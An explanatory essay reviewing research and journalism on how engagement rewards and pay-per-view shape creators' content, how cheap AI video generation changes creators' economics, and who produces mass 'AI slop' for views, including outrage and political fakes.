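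Attention can also make people repeat themselves. Burtch, He and colleagues (2019) anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 users chosen at random, so an award did not indicate that a post was good. *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* reports that the awards led users to post more, but that the extra posts were less novel. The later journal version, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, reports that recipients wrote longer and more frequent posts, especially if they were new to their community, and explored less.

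Not everyone responds to reward in this way. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best-fitting models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at the same pace whatever the response. They also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. The most frequent posters relied more on habit and, in one version of the model, adjusted less when a post got fewer likes than expected. Changing the reward may therefore have less effect on the people who post most.

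### What a feed makes seem normal

People can learn norms from a feed before they post anything. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four preregistered studies, with 7,295 participants in total, of what people learn from feeds on a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement increased the share of moral and emotional political posts that supported the participants' own side. Participants then overestimated how often people posted such things, and this overestimate statistically accounted for a stronger intention to post more of them. However, people may not act on that intention.

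The simulated studies also included a feed with bridging ranking, which favours posts approved by people who usually disagree. This ranking reduced moral and emotional political content, but participants underestimated how common some of it was. So a feed can mislead people about what is normal by hiding content as well as by promoting it.

### Pay by the click

Likes and awards are mild rewards compared with earning a living. In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) tested how writers respond when their pay depends on readership, working with a Kenyan news website that bought short articles from freelancers. The writers chose their own subjects and normally earned 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, for each published article. For five months from September 2017, the site kept 72 writers on that flat fee and switched 74 others, chosen at random, to payment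 by pageviews. The pageview group earned nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views, and above that their pay rose with the number of views.

The site set the new rates so that a typical writer would earn the same as before if nothing changed. But things did change:

| Outcome | Flat-fee writers | Effect of pay by the click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | -0.46 |
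| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 percentage points |
| Share of articles about national rather than local news | 38% | +19 percentage points |
| Positive words per headline | 0.30 | -0.05 |
| Minutes spent on an article | 31 | +8 |
| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | No significant change |

Writers on the new contract published far fewer articles, but each one drew at least three times as many views, so their total daily views rose by 107%. They spent longer on each piece, but the editors were no more impressed than before, which suggests that the extra time went into attracting readers. The text of their articles also became more negative. Balbuzanov and colleagues report an 83% rise in toxicity, but it started from a very low level, and the result did not hold up in two of their three robustness checks.

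This experiment measured content directly and found a much larger change than the 2 to 3% on Twitter, but the 33-point gap probably overstates what paying by the click would do to a whole newsroom. Editors rejected articles that were too similar to existing ones, and as the click-paid writers rushed into politics, the flat-fee writers moved out of it, which widened the gap. Kenya was also in the middle of a disputed presidential election. A court annulled the August vote and a second vote followed in October, so politics may have been an unusually good way to find readers.

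The writers estimated how many views each article would get when they submitted it. The click-paid group's estimates didn't improve, although these writers adapted what they wrote. They seem to have learned which subjects and tones do better on average, but they still couldn't predict well how an individual article would do.

### Losing pay on YouTube

In February 2018, after advertisers boycotted YouTube over hate speech and other offensive videos, the company restricted its payout programme to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Many small channels lost their place. In *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023) compared German channels just below 1,000 subscribers with those just above, reasoning that only luck separated them.

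Over the next six months, the channels that lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos per month, in a sample that averaged 3.2. With only 484 channels, the exact size of this drop is uncertain. The share of likes among reactions to their videos was also 4.8 percentage points lower, though this result is statistically weaker.

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues also conclude that the videos became less diverse, but they measured diversity by counting the different keywords a channel used each month. A channel that uploads fewer videos will usually use fewer keywords, even if it covers the same range of subjects. So the study shows that people make less when they lose their pay, but it is weaker evidence that they make something different. Lost pay may not have been the only cause. Many of these creators probably ran their channels as a hobby, and the researchers argue that losing YouTube partner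 status also discouraged them.

Earlier studies disagree about how advertising income affects the choice of subject. In a 2013 study that Abou El-Komboz and colleagues review, bloggers moved towards popular topics after they began receiving a share of advertising revenue. But Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found that YouTubers who carried more advertising made videos less like their competitors', possibly because viewers dislike advertisements and will leave for a similar channel if there is one. Rewarding audience size therefore doesn't always push everyone towards the same subject, because popular subjects also attract rivals.

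### Publishers and parties after Facebook's 2018 change

A platform can also change the reward by changing the ranking. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents describing a points system in which a like earned one point and a substantial comment 30. As in the invented example of calm and hostile posts, a high weight on comments favours whatever people argue about.

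The Journal reported that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, soon complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and put pressure on his staff to make worse material. It also reported that Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from about half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking.

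These accounts are much weaker evidence than the Kenyan experiment. Publishers and parties that had lost reach had a reason to blame Facebook, the 80% is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and Polish politics may have become more bitter anyway. But the accounts suggest a different mechanism from gradual learning. The Polish team described a deliberate change of strategy, made by people whose job was to watch the numbers. Such a team can read about a new formula and rewrite its plan the same week, without first needing hundreds of small prediction errors.

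### Why did Bluesky users' posting hardly change?

In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, eight weeks of engagement ranking did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. William Brady, who led both that experiment and the 2021 study of outrage, concluded that over two months such ranking changed what people see more reliably than what they do, according to Northwestern University.

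One reason is that the feed changed what participants read but did not reward what they wrote, so the experiment tested norm learning far more than reinforcement learning. The experiment was also too imprecise to detect a change as small as the 2 to 3% found on Twitter.

Eight weeks may also be too short for people to adjust to a new norm, especially if they have posted out of habit for years. But time alone is a poor explanation for the contrast with the other studies, because people can adapt quickly when the reward is clear and they want it. Reddit users posted more within a week of getting three comments, and the click-paid writers in Kenya began getting far more views per article almost as soon as their contracts changed.

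A better explanation is that most Bluesky users had little to gain. An ordinary user may post mainly to talk to friends or to vent, and only a little for the extra likes. The Kenyan writers were not elite professionals, since the site accepted articles from people without qualifications, but a piece that nobody read now earned them nothing. They differed from the Bluesky users less in skill than in how much of their reward depended on the audience.

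The mix of content on a platform can also change because some creators quit, even if nobody changes what they make. Suppose 20 creators make angry videos and 80 make calm ones. The recommender favours the angry videos, so after a year only 2 angry creators have quit, compared with 40 calm ones. Angry creators now make up 18 of the remaining 58, or 31% instead of 20%. This is selection, but someone who looked only at the platform's total output could easily think creators had learned to make angrier videos.

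To tell whether people changed what they make or some of them just quit, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Brady and colleagues did this on Twitter, and Balbuzanov and colleagues compared each Kenyan writer's articles with that writer's own earlier work. The Kenyan move into politics therefore happened partly because individual writers changed, not just because local reporters gave up. But the writers who kept publishing may have been the ones most willing or able to change.

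The Kenyan experiment also shows signs of selection. Under click pay, writers who disliked risk cut their output sharply, while those who enjoyed risk hardly cut theirs. Writers who had already specialised in politics or national news also cut back less than others. When the site let another 71 writers choose between the two contracts, about 31% chose click pay. The political share of that group's articles did not change significantly.

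Real payout programmes are closer to this last arrangement, because creators choose whether to join and how much to depend on them. Selection is therefore likely to matter more on a platform than it did among writers whose contracts a researcher assigned. Over time, a programme that pays by views will tend to keep people who can tolerate an unpredictable income and who are either already good at drawing an audience or willing to learn.

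## How does cheap generation change a creator's best strategy?

When the Kenyan news site began paying by the click, its writers published fewer articles and spent longer on each one. That made sense while an article took at least half an hour of work. A creator who is also paid according to views but can generate a video in minutes may do better by making more videos and spending less time on each.

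Suppose a platform pays $2 per thousand views. A conventional video costs $100 to make and draws 50,000 views, so it earns $100 and its creator breaks even. An AI video draws only 5,000 views, but it costs $1 to make and earns $10. An operator who spends $100 on a hundred of these videos earns $1,000.

| | Conventional video | AI video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $100 | $1 |
| Views | 50,000 | 5,000 |
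| Earnings | $100 | $10 |
| Views needed to break even | 50,000 | 500 |
| Views per dollar spent | 500 | 5,000 |

The AI video stays profitable until its views fall by 90%, to 500. Every video that gets more than 500 views adds to the operator's profit, even if it isn't popular, so she should keep making videos until the next one would get fewer than that.

She also has less reason to spend money on quality. A dollar spent on another AI video brings her 5,000 more views, so spending it to improve an existing video is worthwhile only if that video gains more than 5,000 views, which would more than double its audience. For the conventional creator, a dollar spent on another video brings 500 views, so an improvement that costs a dollar only has to raise a video's audience by more than 1%.

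Low costs also make it easier to gamble. If one video in a hundred becomes a hit, a creator who spends $100 on one conventional video has a 1% chance of a hit, while one who spends it on a hundred AI videos has a 63% chance of at least one. Testing gets cheaper too. An operator who needs fifty videos on betrayals and fifty on canals to learn which subject does better would pay $10,000 for conventional videos and $100 for AI ones.

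### When everyone has the same tool

All this assumes that nobody else does the same. Suppose the platform distributes 5 million views a day and pays $10,000 for them. If every video costs $100, that payment covers the cost of 100 videos a day, with 50,000 views each. If every video costs $1, operators can keep joining until 10,000 videos a day share the same views, at 500 each. At that point they only break even, so only those who started early could earn the $1,000 return.

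The rate paid per view can also fall. *After One-Click Video* (2026) cites a well-known creator who reported in 2022 that his rate had fallen from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views because more creators were sharing a fixed fund.

Uploading many videos can benefit a creator even when viewers dislike them, because a recommender has to show each new video to some people before it can tell how well it does. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) analysed this incentive for creators who can copy their work for free, in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*. A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial, in which software repeatedly picks an item, records how it does, and gradually favours the best ones. In this version, each creator decides how many copies of her items to upload, and her payoff is the total reward, such as clicks, that her uploads collect.

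Shin and colleagues proved that under UCB1, a standard rule that gives every item some trials, a creator always gains by uploading more copies, whatever other creators do, so the best strategy is to upload copies without limit.

On the invented platform, 200 test views per video would be worth 40 cents, which doesn't cover a production cost of $1. But if the cost falls to 10 cents, the operator makes money from the test views even if the recommender never shows the video again.

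When creators make many more videos, testing them takes up a large share of viewers' attention. If a platform with 5 million daily views gives each new video 200 test views, testing uses 0.4% of views at 100 new videos a day and 40% at 10,000. *After One-Click Video* argues that the difficulty of making a video used to screen videos before the platform tested them. In its simulation, a system of test views stayed stable for a year at past levels of production but failed when production rose a hundredfold.

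Shin and colleagues' solution is to have the recommender choose a creator first, and then one of that creator's items. A creator's test views then no longer depend on how many items she uploads, so copying gains her nothing. X's discount on repeated posts by one author similarly reduces the benefit of posting more. But both methods require the platform to know which posts come from the same person, and an operator with fifty accounts could get around them. Shin and colleagues' proof also covers only exact copies. AI variants differ from one another, so an operator may still upload many of them in the hope that one turns out better.

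### Who joins, and who switches to AI?

Economists and computer scientists usually study this competition as a game, in which each player chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice.

In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) used such a game to study when joining a platform is worthwhile for a new creator. Each creator chooses the quality of one item, and higher quality costs more. "Quality" here can mean the probability that a viewer engages with the item, so it refers to what the recommender rewards rather than to merit. Each creator's payoff is her share of a fixed pool of money or attention, minus her costs.

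In one version, creators share the pool in proportion to quality, which resembles payment by views. Suppose ten creators share $1,000 this way, and each point of quality costs them $1 to produce. In equilibrium, each creator makes 90 points, spends $90 and earns $100. A newcomer's first point would earn about $1.11, so she should join if she can make it for less.

A newcomer's decision to join depends only on what her first, mediocre point of quality costs. If a generative model cuts that cost from $5 to 10 cents, people who would have stayed out will join, even if they could never make anything good.

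Whether the established creators survive depends on how the newcomers' costs rise after that. If newcomers could make every point for 10 cents, two of them would be enough to drive out all ten established creators in this example. If each could make only ten cheap points before her costs rose sharply, it would take about a hundred newcomers.

In another version, the platform ranks items by quality and pays fixed prizes by rank. Zhu and colleagues found that a newcomer can't expect to profit, because existing creators already spend all their expected winnings competing with one another. This result holds only if the newcomer has the same costs as everyone else and a perfect item costs more to make than the whole prize pool. A newcomer with a much cheaper tool could still profit.

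Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, asked which existing creators would switch to AI. In their model, each creator's share of viewers' attention is proportional to her "body of content", a single number that combines quality and quantity. She can produce content herself, at a cost, or use AI for free. The AI learns from human work, so its output depends on how much content human creators produce.

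Suppose a creator earns $100 from her own videos and could earn $40 with AI. If her videos cost $70 to make, she keeps $30 and should switch. If they cost $50, she keeps $50 and should carry on. Yao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the more efficient ones don't. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all switch.

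In simulations, better AI reduced humans' total output and earnings, but the few creators who kept making their own work produced and earned more on average, because less efficient rivals had stopped. In a related simulation, where AI was a separate competitor, human creators moved from popular topics to niche ones once the AI was good enough.

Yao and colleagues also describe two creators who never settle on a strategy. When the first switches to AI, the second faces more competition and produces less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first goes back to making her own work, and the second switches to AI. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) similarly finds that when AI tools let creators benefit from one another's effort, both winner-takes-all and proportional rewards can leave creators without a stable set of choices.

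These cycles, and part of the benefit to efficient human creators, depend on the AI's output falling when people make less. But a trained video model doesn't get worse when human creators stop, although it may become dated. The model behind these cycles also gives each AI user one fixed body of content, so she can't respond to a small audience by publishing a hundred times as much. The model of creator payments in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) has the same limitation. These models are therefore more useful for predicting who will switch than how much they will publish.

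### Clickbait and quality can rise together

Cheap generation could also change what creators put effort into. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a game in which each creator makes one item and chooses both its quality and how many "gaming tricks" to use, such as a sensational title. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but viewers like quality and dislike tricks.

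A viewer accepts an item only if it is worth at least as much to her as doing something else. The platform knows which items each viewer would accept, and recommends the one with the highest expected engagement. The creator receives a fixed value if the platform recommends her item, and pays her costs either way.

In equilibrium, items with more tricks tend to have higher quality. A creator who adds a trick makes her item more annoying, so she may have to improve it to keep viewers from leaving. If all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks, and adding tricks takes effort or money, an item with more tricks never has lower quality than one with fewer.

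The researchers looked for this pattern in data from Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit. They measured tricks by readers' ratings of how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The correlation in ranked feeds was positive but weak, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

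Making tricks cheaper can raise the quality of what people watch. Suppose a recommendation is worth $1 to a creator, a unit of quality costs $1, and viewers tolerate one unit of tricks for each unit of quality. If tricks are free, she can spend the whole dollar on one unit of quality and add one unit of tricks. If tricks cost 50 cents a unit, she has to spend part of the dollar on them and can afford only two-thirds of a unit of each.

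Viewers can still be worse off under engagement ranking than if acceptable items were recommended at random. This happens when they all have the same tolerance for tricks and would get some value even from an item that took no effort. Creators competing for engagement add tricks until these use up nearly all the value that viewers would have gained. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to add tricks, so viewers keep that basic value. When viewers differ in their tolerance, either system can serve them better.

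The model doesn't include AI, but it implies that AI tools that mainly make titles and thumbnails cheaper could lead creators to put more into the videos themselves. The argument only works if viewers can recognise a bad item and refuse it. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) suggests that generative AI may make good items harder to identify. The argument also assumes that each creator makes one item and needs it to succeed, whereas an operator with a hundred cheap videos can let most of them fail.

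### What happened on Kuaishou

In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. They studied its Local Life channel, which carries videos related to local businesses. Kuaishou added its own AI video tool to the channel in early 2024. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of active creators used the tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of uploads.

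For their main comparison, the researchers matched creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 with similar creators who never used it. Each pair worked in the same city and content category and had similar numbers of followers, past uploads and past views. The researchers then counted both groups' uploads in April and May. They also matched AI videos with human videos, and individual viewings of each.

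A "valid view" lasts at least seven seconds, or the whole video if the video is shorter. The differences in uploads, total views and showings are typical differences within pairs, and the others are differences in averages.

| Outcome | Matched pairs | AI compared with human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos uploaded per creator in two months | 2,497 | 4 more |
| Total valid views per creator | 2,497 | No meaningful difference |
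| Share of viewings that were valid | 47,288 | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Share of viewings that reached the end | 47,288 | 2.7 percentage points lower |
| Times the platform showed a video in 31 days | 178,854 | 59 fewer |

Creators who used AI thus published more videos for about the same total engagement, even though viewers were less likely to keep watching the AI ones. Shi and colleagues call this "scale over preference". In the invented example, by contrast, the AI operator earned ten times as much. On Kuaishou, any advantage would have come from getting the same views with less work, but the study didn't measure how much time or money creators saved.

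Creators who adopted the tool also kept making videos without it, and those videos still brought in a substantial part of their views. The matched creators were small, with an average of about 15 followers and eight or nine uploads in the previous 60 days, so they may not behave like operators who publish in bulk for a living.

The viewer comparison also has problems. AI videos averaged 21 seconds and human-made videos averaged 41, and the researchers didn't match videos on length. Shorter videos are easier to finish, so the gap in completed views might have been larger between videos of equal length. The matched viewers were also unusually light users, who had watched about 15 minutes of the channel's videos in the previous two weeks. People who watch much more may have different tastes.

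### A recommender that holds AI videos back

Evidence from Kuaishou suggests that engagement recommenders don't simply reward volume. After the supply of AI videos rose, the platform tended to show a typical new one less often. On days with more AI uploads, a larger share of new AI videos got ten views or fewer, and a smaller share got more than a hundred.

Dilution could explain part of this, as on the invented platform, where more videos share the same number of views. But the study found no similar pattern when the supply of human videos grew. For a given supply, AI videos also got more exposure on days when viewers were more willing to watch them. This fits a recommender that shows fewer of the videos that get weak engagement.

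The data can't fully establish that explanation. The test of whether supply or exposure changed first shows only that past supply helps predict later exposure, and something else could have caused both. Kuaishou also labels videos made with its tool, so the company could in principle have lowered their ranking with a separate rule.

As AI supply grew, the channel's overall rates of valid and completed views hardly changed. AI creators as a group gained little from the extra videos. When AI uploads rose by 1%, total valid views of AI videos rose by an estimated 0.13%, compared with 0.51% for human videos when human uploads rose by 1%. Shi and colleagues describe the AI gain as significant, but their confidence interval includes zero, so there may have been no gain.

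The researchers also compared two ranking systems that used the same pool of videos. One relied mainly on how the whole population responded to a video, and the other on each individual's own responses. Among 4,735 matched pairs of users, the share of AI videos in what people saw was about two percentage points lower under the population system.

The paper gives few details of how either system worked. One possible reason for the difference is that when a system ranks videos by the whole population's response, a video that most people have little interest in is shown less to everyone, while a more personal ranking can keep finding the minority who enjoy it. If so, personalisation would help an operator whose videos most people skip. The researchers matched these users rather than assigning them to a system at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

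Matching has the same weakness throughout the study. For example, creators who already planned to post more may have been more likely to try the AI tool. Shi and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured difference could explain away the increase in uploads only if it were more than five times as influential as any factor they measured. That makes the result more credible, but randomly assigning the tool to creators would give better evidence.

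The study also counted videos as AI-generated only if they were made with Kuaishou's own tool. An AI detector flagged 24% of a sample of the supposedly human videos. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have been made with outside tools. If so, the real differences between AI and human videos could be larger than the study found. Four of the ten authors work for Kuaishou, which has an interest in showing that its recommender can handle AI content. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis without the company's data.

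### Does lower exposure cancel out lower costs?

Even with these limits, the Kuaishou study is evidence that engagement ranking doesn't always favour mass-produced AI content. If viewers skip AI videos, a recommender that predicts engagement would tend to show fewer of them. But the videos may still be worth making, even if fewer people see them.

One of the study's regressions implies that AI videos were shown about a sixth as often as comparable human-made ones, a cut of roughly 83%. If the same cut applied to the conventional video in the invented example, its 50,000 views would fall to about 8,300, which would still earn almost $17. An operator who could make the video for $1 would still profit. To remove her profit, the recommender would have to cut the views by 99%, the same percentage by which the cost fell.

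Yet the creators who adopted Kuaishou's tool typically posted only four more videos in two months. The study doesn't explain why. A restaurant may have only so much to advertise, and creators may still have spent time choosing and editing what the tool produced. They had also been using it for only a few weeks.

Production across the whole channel hadn't risen anywhere near a hundredfold either. AI videos made up 30% of uploads, so even if none of them replaced a human video, the total was only about 1.4 times what it would have been without them. Viewers' engagement held steady at that volume, but Kuaishou's data don't show whether it would at the volume that broke the trial system in the *After One-Click Video* simulation.

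## Who makes AI content for reach or pay, and what do they choose to make?

The creators who took up Kuaishou's AI tool had small audiences and posted only slightly more than similar creators without it. Other people publish AI content every day to hundreds of thousands of followers, and some make a living from it. Critics call what they make "AI slop", meaning low-effort AI content published in bulk to gain views. Most of what outsiders know about these operators comes from journalists who traced their accounts, a few interviews, and the lessons operators give one another.

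### Learning the trade

Facebook pages full of AI images were an early example of AI content made for reach or pay. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a Hindi tutorial in which Gyan Abhishek shows people how to earn money from such pages. He scrolls through one with 112,000 followers that mostly posts images of emaciated people, natural disasters and starving children. A picture of a skeletal old man covered in insects had received 700 likes within four hours, and Abhishek told viewers it must have earned $100. At the rate he quoted, $100 per thousand likes, it would have earned $70.

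Another page showed houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms. Abhishek liked this one because most of its traffic came from the United States, where each view earns more advertising money. He thought strange houses attracted Americans and depictions of suffering worked on Indian users. He judged both pages by how many people reacted and how much advertising money those people brought in.

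DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, found similar subjects on the pages they studied. At least 43 pages posted AI-generated images of houses or cabins, 25 of children, 17 of wood carvings and 10 of Jesus. One image drew 1.4 million reactions, comments and shares. Facebook was recommending some of these images to people who didn't follow the pages, and DiResta and Goldstein suspected this was part of the reason for the high engagement. They found some of the pages by tracing captions that appeared on several accounts, so their counts don't measure how common such images were across Facebook.

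For *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’*, Tang and Wikström (2024) interviewed a man in China called Xiaonan, who had started making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and said in a live tutorial that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok that July. He also sold classes and his best prompts. Many of his students were housewives, college students or unemployed people. Some creators also drove for Uber or sold goods in the street. One stay-at-home mother said the work was more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food.

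People who sell lessons on making AI content have a reason to exaggerate how much it earns, and people who failed at it rarely give tutorials. Operators' own earnings figures therefore show, at best, what successful operators make.

### What it pays

Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes AI videos about a kitten and its muscular father. He told NPR that he made $9,000 in May 2025, his best month (MPR News, *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*). That is more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he expects after college. He earned that much because he added characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular family of AI-generated memes that includes a shark in Nike sneakers.

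Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* gives much larger figures. It estimates that the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, whose star is a realistic monkey, earns $4.25 million a year. Kapwing runs an online video editor, and its reports also bring it publicity. It took its estimates from Social Blade, a site that multiplies a channel's views by an average rate, which works out at about $2 per thousand views for this channel.

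Garilao's experience suggests that this rate is too high for some channels. His videos had nearly 500 million views, which at $2 per thousand would have earned him almost $1 million. Even at $9,000 every month, earning that much would have taken him about nine years, far longer than AI video of this kind has existed. Kapwing's wider total, which the Daily Dot gives as $117 million a year for 278 AI slop channels, may be too high for the same reason.

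Even a much lower rate can be attractive where wages are low. The journalist Max Read finds that most slop producers live in middle-income countries such as Ukraine, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage (cited in The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*).

Getting paid is harder than getting views, though. As of August 2026, TikTok's payout programme required 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026). The programme is open in only eight countries, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *When Polarization Pays*. Some creators told the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita that they disguised their location to join.

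### How much of a feed is AI slop?

The best-known estimates of how much AI slop people see also come from Kapwing. In October 2025, its staff opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts (short vertical videos). They counted 104, or 21%, as AI-generated. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 and counted 294 of 500 videos, or 59%, as AI slop.

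This kind of test measures what a recommender shows a user it has almost no data on. Price (2026) explains in *Where AI slop fits into algorithmic visibility* that when a platform has little viewing history, it relies more on what engages people in general. The results are therefore useful evidence about a platform's defaults, but established users may see much more or much less AI content.

Each figure also comes from a single account, as Southern (2026) notes for TikTok in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. The 500 videos aren't independent samples, because the feed adapts as the user scrolls. A tester who pauses over an odd clip to decide whether it is AI may get more odd clips. A second account might have produced quite a different percentage.

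Kapwing concludes that TikTok shows new users almost three times as much slop as YouTube does. But the two tests were seven months apart, so growth in AI video may explain some of the gap.

The figures also depend on what counts as slop. Kapwing defines it as careless, low-quality, automatically generated content distributed to farm views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. Viewers can't reliably tell how much care went into a clip or why it was posted, so for the TikTok count Kapwing used a simpler rule. It counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. That rule includes carefully made AI films but misses careless fakes that look real. Kapwing also changed its label for the 104 YouTube videos, from "AI-generated" in its first report to "AI brainrot" in its second.

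*Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that whether content is slop depends on human judgement as well as on the content's features, so researchers need to study what people call slop and why. Commenters call Garilao's kitten videos slop, for example, but he spends an hour or two on each and writes jokes that he finds funny.

The 278 channels in Kapwing's earnings estimate made up less than 2% of the 15,000 popular channels on the list they came from. But a small share of channels can fill a much larger share of a feed if they post often or the recommender favours them.

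*Synthetic Politics* (2025) found a similar concentration in political posts. The paper examined 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images from around the 2024 US election. About 10% of the people who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of them. AI images were ten times as prevalent as AI text, although AI-written tweets may be harder to detect.

Estimates of production are larger still. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from several video generators to get about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from one service, Grok Imagine. These estimates don't measure what people see, since many generated videos may never reach a public feed.

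### How much of it is outrage?

Some AI slop is designed to make people angry about politics. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) describes YouTube channels that invent the economic collapse of American states run by Democrats. One published a false story that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and Donald Trump reposted it. Another, New York Reports, got about 200,000 views for a video claiming that JPMorgan had left New York for good, and nearly 300,000 for one about Wells Fargo abandoning California.

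A month later, Tani (2026) reported in *Paid actors, AI writing* on a network of about a dozen channels where paid actors read scripts that appeared to be at least partly AI-written. Most of the videos attacked Democratic politicians. Tani calls the hosts "ghost creators" and reports that the network had more than 45 million views. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, analysed 622 of the transcripts. The Next Web reports that the most common themes were taxes, budget problems and businesses leaving Democratic-run states.

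Other channels make content hostile to Trump. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* identified 24 channels that mainly post AI videos about courts and police. Two of them used a fake Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Trump, to warn of legal trouble for Trump and his allies, and drew more than a million views.

DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, has investigated AI-generated channels that cover war and Canadian politics. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that mixed invented events into war reporting. *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes partisan channels with more than five million views.

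These numbers look different beside the most popular channels that Kapwing found:

| Subject | Channels | Total views | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A monkey in human situations | 1 | 2.07 billion | Kapwing |
| Cute pets defeating wild animals | 1 | 2.02 billion | Kapwing |
| Stories based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball* | 1 | 1.28 billion | Kapwing |
| War news with invented events | More than 24 | Nearly 2 billion | DFRLab |
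| Courts, police and legal disputes | 24 | 1.7 billion | Indicator |
| Mostly attacks on Democrats | About 12 | 45 million | Tani |
| Partisan Canadian news | At least 12 | More than 5 million | DFRLab |

The monkey channel alone had about 46 times as many views as the whole network of ghost creators. Religious content also does well. Imperio de Jesus, a Spanish channel, had 5.87 million subscribers, the second most of any AI slop channel in Kapwing's study. Its videos give Jesus quiz questions to answer so that he can defeat Satan or the Grinch.

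Kapwing checked 10,742 TikTok videos from the pages of popular hashtags. The share it classified as slop was highest for children's videos, at 57.4%, followed by science and education at 35.0%, health at 33.8% and history at 33.5%. For fashion, it was 1.3%. Under the hashtag #cartoonkids, people had made only three of 100 videos.

The comparison doesn't show what share of AI slop is outrage, because none of these studies classified a random sample of AI videos by tone. Kapwing started from the top 100 trending channels in each country, so it was bound to find huge ones, while the other investigators looked for deception or political harm. Tani's impression is that political content is a relatively small part of the slop on YouTube, which fits the evidence, but he gives no count.

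Hostile videos may also earn more than their view counts suggest. In the ghost-creator network, 85% of one channel's viewers were American, and three other channels had almost identical audiences. American views earn more, as Abhishek told his students, so an angry political video could earn more per view than a monkey video with a mostly Indian audience. Neither operator has published the accounts needed to confirm this.

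Political slop can also be flattering. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found a wave of Facebook posts with AI images and invented heart-warming stories about UK politicians, including one about kindness to animals. Readers praised the posts. This recalls the research on solidarity after political crises, and it lets operators use politicians' names without attacking anyone.

### Hostility from people with no stake in the dispute

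A devout Muslim in Pakistan is the clearest case of an operator who sells hostility he has no reason to share. *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) traces him through Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers. The page posted calls to deport all Muslims from the UK and a fake video of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in Islamic dress. He also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran.

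He said the page earned him about $1,500 a month through Meta's payout programme. He had learned the business from YouTube tutorials and from creators he paid to teach him, and he now taught students for free. He told the reporters, in Urdu, that his English was poor and he hadn't understood the posts. "I just knew that I was getting views," he said. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but whether or not he understood the posts, he seems unlikely to have made them out of hatred for Muslims.

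His case also shows that an operator with generative tools needs to know only which subject gets views. To write the posts himself, he would need to know enough English and British politics to offend or please his audience. He did not need AI for every post, though, and also copied real protest videos from other platforms to Facebook.

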